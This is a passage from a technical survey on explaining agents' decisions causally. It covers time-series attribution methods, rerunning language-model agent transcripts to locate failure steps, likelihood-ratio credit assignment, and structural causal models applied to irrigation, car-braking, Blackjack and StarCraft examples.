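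Part of the smearing may come from the design of these networks rather than from what they learn, because a memory that keeps a trace of everything gives old frames some influence unless later layers cancel it. Comparing recall density in frozen and trained versions of the same agent would help test this.

### Methods from time-series prediction

Researchers who explain medical predictions have a similar problem. A network may update a patient's estimated risk of death every hour, and doctors want to know which earlier measurement changed the estimate. A heart rate measured at 3 a.m. may affect the estimate only hours later, and the readings at 4 and 5 a.m. may contain much of the same information.

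Tonekaboni, Campbell and colleagues (2020), in *What went wrong and when?*, proposed FIT, short for Feature Importance in Time. It measures how much of a sudden change in the prediction one new measurement can explain. If X₀:ₜ is all the data up to time t and x is the new value of the measurement, its score is

D(p(y | X₀:ₜ) ‖ p(y | X₀:ₜ₋₁)) − D(p(y | X₀:ₜ) ‖ p(y | X₀:ₜ₋₁, x))

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The first term is the whole change in the prediction at time t. The second is the part that remains unexplained if x is the only new value we know. A separate network fills in the other new values with plausible ones, based on the past and on x.

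Suppose a patient's estimated risk jumps from 10 to 60 percent. With only the new heart rate, the estimate would be 50 percent, and with only the new temperature it would stay at 10 percent. Measured by KL divergence (in nats), the whole change is 0.75 and the part the heart rate doesn't explain is 0.02, so the heart rate scores 0.73. The temperature scores zero because it explains none of the change.

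FIT measures only immediate changes. Agent M's next action is the same whichever cue it sees, so FIT would give the cue a score of zero. At the junction, FIT could credit only the new observation.

Leung, Rooke and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Prediction*, addressed this with WinIT, short for Windowed Feature Importance in Time. To score a measurement at time a for its effect on the prediction at a later time b, WinIT uses the difference

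I(a, b) = i(a, b) − i(a + 1, b)

where i(a, b) is how much the prediction at b changes when we replace every value of that measurement from a to b. Replacing just the value at a would often have no effect, because the next values reveal almost the same thing. The subtraction isolates what the value at a adds to the values after it. A generator produces the replacements from the data before the gap. The final score averages I(a, b) over a window of later predictions.

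WinIT assigns all the importance to the first of agent R's two matching cues, at steps 0 and 1, although the second carries the same information. If the generator replaces both cues, the new values are equally likely to indicate either side, and R's certain turn becomes a 50–50 choice. If it replaces only the second, the first cue determines the replacement, so R turns as before.

It would do so even if R's network used only the second cue. The score correctly identifies when the information became available, but not which observation the network used. The score is closer to a Granger test than to a removal test, because the generator can recover the missing information from elsewhere. An ordinary removal test, which replaces the second cue with its opposite, would show that this network uses that cue.

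Dynamask, a method by Jonathan Crabbé and Mihaela van der Schaar, instead learns one mask over all measurements and time steps, and nearly all of its values are 0 or 1. The mask resembles the TSCI model's masks but covers the whole series rather than a stack of four frames.

Leung and colleagues compared the methods on artificial series with a known cause. A spike in the first of three series changes a label from 0 to 1, either immediately or two steps later. The scores below measure how well each method identified that spike, where 1 is perfect.

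| Method | Immediate change | Change after two steps |
|---|---|---|
| WinIT | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| Replacing one value at a time | 0.944 | 0.005 |
| FIT | 0.803 | 0.002 |
| Dynamask | 0.503 | 0.502 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.378 | 0.421 |

FIT was useless here even with a delay of just two steps. Dynamask usually ranked the right spike first, but its scores understate this because its nearly binary masks contain many ties, which make this kind of score unreliable. WinIT's success depends on the length of its window. With a delay of two steps, its performance improved until the window covered three steps, including the present one. The researchers otherwise used a window of 10 steps, which would just miss the effect of M's cue ten steps later. A longer window helps, but computing time grows in proportion to its length.

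All these methods leave the other recorded series unchanged, so like recall density they would miss the effect of agent W's cue.

### When saliency finds the right time but the wrong feature

In *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) tested ordinary saliency methods on 70 artificial datasets. In a typical dataset, each example had 50 series of 50 time steps filled with noise. They raised the values in a small block for one class and lowered them for the other. They then trained several types of network to recognise the class and checked whether saliency maps highlighted the block. They reported results only from networks with accuracy above 95 percent.

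The methods often found the right time steps, but within those steps they tended to highlight nearly all the series, including those that contained no information. The maps were much more accurate when the researchers gave the same data to an image-recognition network, which treats the whole table as a picture. They also improved when the data formed a single long series. The problem therefore arises when a network processes many features step by step, though Ismail and colleagues do not establish its exact mathematical cause.

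Their remedy scores time and features separately. It hides all the values at one time step and measures how much the saliency map changes. For the steps that matter most, it does the same with each feature, then multiplies the two scores. This raised a combined measure of precision and recall for gradient maps from 0.331 to 0.399 on one dataset and from 0.225 to 0.335 on another, where a perfect score is 1.

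For agents, these results suggest that claims about which frame mattered deserve more trust than claims about which part of it mattered. Recall density adds up all the pixels in each frame, so it doesn't depend on telling them apart, while a picture of the important pixels in a frame from 50 steps ago does.

Ismail and colleagues also found that hiding the values a saliency map ranked highest could sharply reduce the model's accuracy even when the map was poor. In most cases, the methods with the steepest falls in accuracy had the lowest precision and recall. Deletion tests like this can therefore mislead researchers, who often use them when they don't know which values matter.

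Later work found that the results of such tests also depend on how many values are hidden. Hiding a measurement in a time series requires hiding some of the values that follow, because they contain similar information. Leung and colleagues compared several rules for how many to hide, using a network that uses 48 hours of hospital data to predict deaths. WinIT did best under every rule, but the ranking of the other methods changed. Hiding everything from the selected value to the end of the series removes more data when that value is early, so this rule puts methods that favour recent values at a disadvantage. Integrated gradients favoured recent values, probably because gradients shrink as they pass back through many steps.

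Balestra, Li and Müller (2023), in *On the Consistency and Robustness of Saliency Explanations for Time Series Classification*, again found flaws in the explanations from both gradient and perturbation methods. A method that works on one network or dataset should still be tested on others.

### Rerunning a language model from an earlier step

A language-model agent carries out tasks by writing text, some of which calls tools such as a web search, then reading the results and continuing. Its main memory is the transcript of everything so far, which an analyst can read and edit. These transcripts can be very long. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, cites software engineering agents that took 64 turns on average and used about 131,000 tokens, which are words or parts of words. Developers often train these agents with a single reward at the end, so they also want to know which steps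 contributed to it.

An analyst can measure a past step's direct effect on the next action by changing that step and leaving the rest of the transcript as it was. Letting the agent rewrite everything after the changed step measures the total effect instead.

*Thought Anchors* (2025) measures total effects within a model's reasoning. The researchers resampled the model's reasoning from a chosen sentence onwards, then compared the resulting answers using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. They tested two small models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained with reinforcement learning. Sentences containing a plan or an expression of uncertainty influenced the answer more than sentences containing a calculation or a recalled fact.

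This doesn't mean the calculations were unnecessary. Suppose a sentence contains the calculation 17 × 6 = 102. If the model writes the sentence again, it will probably get 102 again, and the answer won't change. But if we replaced 102 with 112, the answer might well be wrong. Resampling measures how much the answer depends on the model writing this sentence instead of another it might have written, while replacing the sentence with a false one measures how much the answer depends on the sentence's content.

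Similar methods look for the step that caused a run to fail. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) defines this step for systems in which several language-model agents work together. The definition assumes an oracle that gives the ideal action at every step. We replace one action with the ideal one and let the agents continue as usual. The "decisive failure step" is the earliest step where this change turns failure into success.

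The earliest step where a correction would have made the run succeed does not have to contain a mistake. Suppose an agent books a flight for the wrong day at step 6. An ideal agent might have asked the customer to confirm the date at step 2, which would also have prevented the failure. Step 2 is then the decisive step under this definition, although most people would blame step 6. If a run contains two errors that are each enough to make it fail, no single correction helps, so there is no decisive step.

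Chance is another difficulty. Suppose an agent succeeds in 30 percent of reruns from any step, even without a correction. If we rerun the agent once from each of 20 steps, at least one rerun will almost certainly succeed by luck, and the earliest success will come at about the third step on average. We therefore need to rerun the agent many times from each step and compare the results with reruns that contain no correction.

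*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) lets the same agent choose again at one step and measures how the probability of each outcome changes. Rerunning from an early step also gives the agent another chance at every later step, so the early step can get credit for avoiding a later mistake. The method includes a rule to correct for this. The researchers checked their results on artificial runs in which they knew the true causes.

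For errors that interact, the method estimates Shapley values, which average a step's contribution over every order in which we could correct the steps. If either of two errors is enough to ruin a run, correcting one helps only if we have already corrected the other. Each error comes second in half of the orders, so each gets a score of ½. The same calculation would divide the credit equally between R's two cues if its network could use either. But the number of combinations doubles with every additional step, so for long runs we can only estimate the values from a sample.

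Resampling can also miss a habitual mistake. If an agent always reads 4/5 as the fourth of May when the customer means the fifth of April, the resampled action will usually repeat the mistake, and the outcome will hardly change. Replacing the action with a correct one would reveal the problem.

*CausalFlow* (2026) makes such replacements and reruns the steps that follow. It found a small, validated correction for 42.7 percent of failed runs. This is the success rate for repairs, not for finding the original error, since a correction at one step can make up for a mistake at another. Corrections were validated either by rerunning the agent or by predicting the outcome, and only a rerun tests a correction's effect.

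A rerun also has to start from the same situation. Zhang proves that, if we restore everything relevant before the step and treat both versions alike afterwards, the average difference in reward is an unbiased estimate of the step's effect compared with the chosen alternative. Feeding the old transcript back to the model may not be enough, because this doesn't restore a website that has changed or a file the agent has deleted, and the model's internal computation may also differ slightly. Zhang recommends repeating the run unchanged to see how much the results vary on their own.

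### Scoring a log without rerunning it

Reruns are expensive, and some are impossible because actions such as sending an email can't be undone. *FALAT* (2026) instead has a language model look for the decisive error in the log. The model compares nearby steps, gives arguments for and against each one, and decides whether correcting only that step would have made the final answer correct. The model answers this last question, which the prompt labels a "counterfactual test", without changing the step or rerunning the agent. Its answer is therefore a prediction about an intervention, and we would need real reruns to measure its accuracy.

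Chakrabarti and Indurthi (2026), in *RELACE*, use the agent's own probabilities to decide how much credit each action deserves during training. After a run, they calculate how likely the agent's model was to write each action given what it had read at the time. They then add the final observation to the prompt and calculate the likelihood of the same action again. The ratio of the two is

u = (likelihood with the outcome) / (likelihood without it)

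Longer actions normally have lower likelihoods, so the method averages likelihood per token. It then divides each ratio by the average ratio for the run, limits extreme values, and uses the result to weight the reward for the corresponding action.

Suppose three actions have likelihoods of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.4 without the outcome and 0.6, 0.8 and 0.8 with it. Their ratios are 1.2, 1 and 2, with an average of 1.4. Ignoring the limits, the weights are about 0.86, 0.71 and 1.43, so the third action gets the most credit. If the run earned a reward of zero, however, all the weighted rewards are also zero, so the weights can't show which action caused the failure.

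With a language model of 1.5 billion parameters, agents trained with RELACE had a success rate of 96.35 percent in ALFWorld, a simulated household, and 79.43 percent in WebShop, a simulated online shop. GiGPO, an earlier method that compares actions taken from the same observed state, reached 90.88 and 73.83 percent. Using only the likelihood with the outcome gave 75.78 percent in WebShop, so dividing by the original likelihood seems to help. These results show that the weights are useful for training, but they don't measure how often the weights identify the actions that made a difference. Chakrabarti and Indurthi write that the weights represent "retrospective relevance rather than causal contribution".

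The ratio is still related to a causal question. If all the probabilities were exact, Bayes' rule would give

P(action | history, outcome) / P(action | history) = P(outcome | history, action) / P(outcome | history)

The right-hand side measures how much knowing the action changes the prediction of the outcome when the history is already known. Granger proposed this kind of comparison, and here the action is the possible cause and the outcome is the effect. In practice, the left-hand side comes from a language model whose prompt includes the outcome, and the model's probabilities may not follow Bayes' rule.

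Even an exact ratio could give credit to the wrong action, because the outcome here is the whole final observation. Suppose a household agent switches on a lamp for no reason and then completes its task of putting a cup on the desk. If the final observation mentions the lit lamp, the model can use it to predict that the agent switched the lamp on, so that action gets a high ratio even though it contributed nothing to the reward.

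Zhang shows that it can be impossible to tell from a log whether an action helped or hurt. Suppose an agent phones a customer on half the days and sends an email on the other half, depending on something the log doesn't record, and always succeeds. Perhaps phoning would have worked every day, while email would have failed on the days when the agent phoned. Always phoning instead of always emailing would then raise the success rate from 50 to 100 percent. But if email would have worked every day, and phoning would have failed on the days when the agent emailed, the same change would lower the success rate from 100 to 50 percent. The log is identical in both cases, so nobody could tell them apart from the log alone.

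This problem disappears if the log contains everything the model read and the model chooses between phone and email at random, with probabilities that depend only on that text. Nothing hidden can then influence both the choice and the result. The model must also have some chance of choosing either option in each situation, because a log of an agent that always phones gives no information about the effect of emailing. Many logs do not contain everything the model read. They may include only a summary of a web page that the agent read in full, or omit notes that it kept in a separate file.

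## How do structural causal models trace an effect that passes through the world?

To find an effect that passes through the world, we normally have to change something and let the agent act again. We can't do that if the episode took place in a real field or on a real road. A structural causal model lets us calculate the new episode instead, if we know or can learn how each variable depends on the others.

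### Equations, interventions and counterfactuals

A structural causal model is a graph of variables in which an equation gives each variable from its direct causes and noise:

V = f(direct causes of V, U)

The noise U stands for every influence the graph leaves out. Agent W, which steps into the lane on the cue's side, needs only two equations: lane = cue and turn = lane. Suppose W slips at random in 10 percent of walks and lands in the lane opposite the cue. The slip is then the noise in the first equation.

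To intervene on a variable, we replace its equation with a fixed value and keep all the other equations. If we set the cue to right, W turns right in 90 percent of walks. Setting a variable differs from observing it. If we see W in the right lane, we can infer that the cue was probably right, but we learn nothing about the cue if we put W there ourselves.

A counterfactual is about one walk that has already happened. Suppose W got a left cue but ended up in the right lane and turned right. To work out what W would have done with a right cue, we first infer the noise from what we saw, which tells us that W must have slipped. We then change the cue, keep the slip and recalculate. W would have slipped into the left lane and turned left, even though a right cue usually leads to a right turn.

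The answer depends on having the right equation for the noise. Suppose W never slips, but wind blows it into the left lane in 10 percent of walks and into the right lane in another 10 percent, whatever the cue. W still ends on the cued side 90 percent of the time, so even an experiment that sets the cue at random can't distinguish wind from slips. But if wind blew W into the right lane, W would have turned right after either cue. A similar ambiguity affects training. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the same recordings can fit several models of a decision problem, and that these models can favour different policies.

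### From a graph to an importance score

*Causal Explanation for Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2022) uses counterfactuals to score how much each variable matters to an action. The method starts with a trained policy, recordings of its behaviour and a graph assumed to be correct. The variables are named quantities, such as humidity or speed. The graph's arrows link variables within a step, variables to the action, and one step to the next.

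The researchers learn the equations from the recordings, using linear regression or a small neural network. They assume that noise is simply added:

V = f(direct causes of V) + U

This makes the noise easy to recover. If the equation predicts 0.7 and the recorded value is 0.9, the noise is 0.2. The importance of variable i is then

wᵢ = |A(sᵢ + δ) − a| / δ

Here, a is the action the agent took, and A(sᵢ + δ) is the action it would have taken if variable i had been larger by a small amount δ. The researchers find this second action by keeping the recovered noise and recalculating everything that depends on variable i. They do the same for a decrease and average the two scores.

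One of their examples has these equations:

s₂ = 2s₁ + u₂

a = s₁ − 2s₂² + 3s₃ + uₐ

In the recorded case, s₁ is 0.5 and s₂ is 0.86, so u₂ must be −0.14. Raising s₁ by 0.1 directly raises the action by 0.1, but it also raises s₂ to 1.06, which lowers the action by 2 × (1.06² − 0.86²) ≈ 0.77. The action therefore falls by 0.67, giving a score of 6.7. Lowering s₁ by 0.1 gives a score of 5.1, so the average score is 5.9. If we held s₂ fixed, as a saliency map does, the score would be 1 and the action would move in the opposite direction. The score doesn't show this difference in direction because the formula uses absolute values.

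To study causes from earlier time steps, Wang and colleagues chain copies of the graph, one for each step, and use the same equations in every copy. A change to Monday's humidity can then spread through the chain to Thursday's irrigation.

These graphs have no variable for the agent's memory, so they need some changes to suit recurrent agents. For example, if the graph leaves out the bit that agent M stores, the equations can't predict M's turn, and the noise term accounts for it instead. The counterfactual calculation keeps the same noise, so the turn stays the same when we change the cue. The cue would then score zero even though it determines the turn.

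### Irrigation, a braking car and Blackjack

In the irrigation task, a policy decides each day how much water to give a crop. It receives the humidity, the crop's weight and the solar radiation, and it gives more water to a heavier crop. It has no rainfall reading, but rain raises the humidity, and Wang and colleagues' method gave rain a score too. The method also scored humidity higher than a saliency map did. Wang and colleagues attribute the higher score to a second route, in which humidity affects irrigation through the crop's weight.

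In the equations used to simulate the field, humidity has little effect on irrigation through the crop's weight. On the day analysed, raising humidity by 0.1 directly lowers irrigation by about 0.06, while the resulting change in the crop's weight alters irrigation by only a few thousandths. Part of humidity's higher score may therefore come from errors in the learned equations. Rain has a much larger indirect effect, since raising it by 0.1 lowers irrigation by about 0.04 through humidity.

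In the collision task, a car has to reach the end of a road as quickly as possible and stop there. The best policy accelerates as hard as it can, then brakes as hard as it can once the distance to the end falls to a critical value. The policy ignores the distance from the start, so a saliency map gives that distance a score of zero throughout. But in Wang and colleagues' graph, the distance from the start determines the distance to the end, and both distances reach a peak importance of 0.502 around the time the car begins to brake.

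The score of 0.502 depends on δ, so it means little on its own, and we can only compare it with scores that use the same δ. Because the car always accelerates or brakes fully, changing its position by δ either flips the action or leaves it unchanged. When the action flips, a larger δ gives a lower score, since the change in action is divided by δ. A larger δ also gives more steps a score above zero, because it can push the car past the critical distance from further away.

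A score of zero can also have different explanations. The car's speed one step earlier affects its present position but scored zero, presumably because a small change in speed for one short step rarely changes the action. The earlier distance to the end also scored zero, but the graph treats it as a measurement, and changing an old measurement doesn't move the car. The two distances always add up to the length of the road, so the recordings can't show which one determines the other, and the researchers had to choose the direction of that arrow based on physics.

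In blackjack, an influence can last for several steps. The player tries to get close to 21 without exceeding it, and at each step either draws another card or sticks, which ends the player's turn. The recovered noise includes the cards the player drew. Suppose the player has 8, draws a 4 and then a 3, and reaches 15. If the player had started with 9, the same cards would have given 16. Adding a point to any earlier hand usually adds a point to the final one, so past hands had nearly constant importance for the decision at step 4. The policy only receives the current hand, so earlier hands influence the decision entirely through the game.

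In Blackjack, one extra point seldom changes the agent's decision, so the score based on actions is usually zero. Wang and colleagues therefore also measured the change in the Q-value. This second score can favour variables that affect the reward but not the choice. In another of their examples, the reward is 100s₂ + a·s₁, where a is the action and s₁ and s₂ are state variables. The best action depends only on s₁, but the Q-value score is 100 for s₂ and about 1 for s₁.

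Past actions mattered less the further back they were. The researchers consider this reasonable because an old action should generally have less effect. But if the player had stuck at step 1, there would have been no decision at step 4, so it's unclear what the score for the earlier action measures.

In Lunar Lander, where an agent lands a small rocket, adding the causal graph made the scores for the current step differ from those of a saliency map only for the rocket's position and angle. These variables also affect whether the rocket's legs touch the ground.

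### Can a variable the policy ignores explain its action?

Whether the distance from the start can explain the car's braking depends on whether we ask about the network alone or about the whole system of network, car and road.

We can test the network by altering one reading at a time. Changing the reported distance from the start does nothing, so the saliency map's zero for that reading is correct, while changing the reported distance to the end can make the car brake too early. An engineer who suspects a faulty sensor needs this information. We can test the whole system by moving the car forward, which changes both distances and makes the car brake earlier than it otherwise would. The car's position is therefore a cause of the braking, although the policy doesn't use the distance from the start.

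The zero correctly describes the network, although Wang and colleagues present it as a weakness of saliency. Their stronger argument is that changing one variable without changing related ones may create an impossible situation, such as two distances that do not add up to the length of the road. However, their own method also does this when it scores the distance to the end, because their graph has no arrow from that variable to the distance from the start.

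An explanation of the irrigation network's inputs can't include rain, because rain isn't one of them. A farmer who asks why a field received so little water may still want to know that it rained.

### Is saliency associational?

Wang and colleagues call saliency maps associational, meaning they show which things occur together, not which cause which. Atrey and colleagues instead treat the maps as interventions on pixels.

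Atrey and colleagues are right about blurring, object masking and gradients, because these methods measure how the real policy responds to a chosen change in its input. Wang and colleagues argue that saliency only conditions on a changed value, as if we had happened to observe it. But given all its inputs, the policy's output doesn't depend on whether we observed those inputs or set them. Wang and colleagues also write that associational methods capture direct effects, even though direct effects are causal. They are right that saliency misses indirect effects, but this doesn't make it associational.

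The label does apply to scores from a model fitted to recordings. In recordings of the car, both distances predict braking equally well, so a regression could put all the weight on the distance from the start, even though the policy doesn't use it.

Atrey and colleagues' description also doesn't fit the attention maps in their survey, which show weights that the network calculates as it runs. Making these maps doesn't require changing an input, so we need a separate test to find out whether a highlighted area affects the action.

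### Explanations that start from the action

Several methods also use causal graphs but follow an action forward to its consequences. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) introduced the action influence model, in which each arrow belongs to a particular action. For example, the number of workers affects the number of supply depots only when the agent builds a depot. Experts draw the graph, and the method learns the equations while the agent trains.

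The method explains an action by following the arrows from it to a reward. In the strategy game StarCraft II, someone might ask why the agent built a supply depot instead of barracks. The answer is that the agent had 1 depot, whereas 3 would have favoured barracks, and that the goal is to destroy more enemy units and buildings. This describes what the action is good for in the game, but it doesn't show whether the agent's network represents such a goal or which earlier observation led to the action.

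Madumal and colleagues tested the explanations on 120 people, who had to predict the agent's next action in eight clips. Participants averaged 10.9 out of 16 with these explanations and 8.5 without any. Answering "I don't know" every time would have scored 8. The explanations had no significant effect on trust.

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (Yu, Ruan and Xing, 2023) removes the need for experts to draw the graph. The method adds an arrow from a present variable to a future one if the two are still related given all the other present variables. This is essentially Granger's condition for one-step prediction. A neural network then learns how strong each arrow is under each action, and the method follows the strong arrows to a reward.

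In an artificial environment with misleading correlations, the method recovered the true dependencies with 99.3 percent accuracy, compared with 90 percent for the same network without the graph-finding step. But when an agent learned to produce soldiers in StarCraft II, the method found no link between the number of workers and the amount of money, although workers earn money. Yu and colleagues explain that the agent had not experimented enough with building workers. An arrow may therefore be missing because of how the agent behaved, even when the link exists in the game.

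In *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025) summarise what makes a policy succeed or fail. They add small random changes to the agent's actions and record the total reward. Because the changes are random, no confounder can influence both the changes and the reward. The method then compresses the whole episode into one number, chosen so that changing the actions affects this number and the reward in a consistent way. For a certain class of models, they prove that any exact solution is unique apart from its scale and starting point.

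Their method found that one policy for swinging up a pendulum did better clockwise than anticlockwise, although the task is symmetrical. For a simulated table-tennis robot, it linked low rewards to swinging the arm too early and to balls that bounced close to the net. Only the robot's actions were randomly changed, so the result about the balls relies on natural differences between episodes. An analysis of 400 missed balls was consistent with what the method found about which balls were difficult.

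| Method | What the analyst needs | What the method explains |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | a causal graph and recordings | how much each variable affected one action |
| Madumal and colleagues | a graph with an action on each arrow | how an action leads to reward |
| Yu and colleagues | a list of variables and recordings | how an action leads to reward |
| Kekić and colleagues | new episodes with disturbed actions | what raises or lowers total reward |

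Of these methods, only that of Wang and colleagues gives a score for how an earlier observation affects a later action.

### Larger graphs and images

These methods work best with a few well-chosen variables. Wang and colleagues use three variables for their car and eight for their lunar lander. Yu and colleagues reduced hundreds of StarCraft variables to six before searching for a causal graph. Images are harder because someone first has to identify the objects. Errors in the graph or its equations also carry over into the counterfactuals computed from them.

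*CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) presents a faster way to find a causal graph. For each pair of variables, the method fits a model that predicts the next change in one from the present value of the other, accounting for the remaining variables. It draws an arrow if at least 97.5 percent of the estimated effects have the same sign. With 14 variables from a strategy game, this took half a second, compared with 7.4 and 20.9 seconds for two standard methods.

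Unlike a Granger test, these models leave out the present value of the variable whose change they predict, so the graph could include a false arrow between that variable and one that merely moves with it. The method also assumes that the analyst has recorded every relevant variable. Zhang and colleagues say the graphs summarise behaviour, not the network's internal reasoning. Experts still have to choose the variables, and graphs with hundreds of them are still hard to learn and display.

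When a graph covers many steps, narrowing down which past observations to examine can also help. *From Causal Graphs to Markovian States* (Xu, Maasch and Gan, 2026) gives a procedure that works backwards through a known graph to find a minimal set of past variables that an agent needs to act optimally. The procedure can suggest which observations to test first, but it can't rule out an influence from the others, because an agent may use more than it needs. In the paper's experiments, networks that received only the minimal set often learned no better, and sometimes worse, than networks that received every variable from the last several steps.

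Other researchers are trying to find suitable variables in images. *Causal-JEPA* (2026) describes a model that represents a scene as objects and learns to infer a hidden object from the others. An agent planned about as well with this model as with models based on image patches, while using 1 percent as many input features. However, the model doesn't produce a causal graph. *CausalVAE as a Plug-in for World Models* (2026) adds an explicit causal structure to the variables that an image-based model uses for prediction.

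In *Look Back*, Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026) calculate counterfactuals from images without listing any objects. They train a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image, to predict the next frame of a game from the current frame and the action. To analyse a recorded step, they run the model backwards and recover the noise that would have produced the real next frame. They then change the action and run the model forwards with the same noise.

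One test used Chrome's dinosaur game, in which the player jumps over cacti and ducks under birds. If the dinosaur stood still in the recording, the model can show it jumping while the same obstacles approach. An ordinary prediction might show different obstacles, making it hard to isolate the effect of the jump. The average error in the obstacles' pixels was 2.34 with recovered noise and 9.57 without it.

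Kim and colleagues developed the method for training agents, but an analyst could also use it to estimate an effect that passes through the world without rerunning the game. The analyst would change an early frame, keep the recovered noise and let the policy act in the predicted frames that follow. The choice of causal model would matter more here than in training. Kim and colleagues prove that any causal model that matches the environment's probabilities gives correct training updates on average, provided its counterfactuals are exact. But two such models can still give different counterfactuals for a particular episode, as the models with slips and wind do for agent W's turn.
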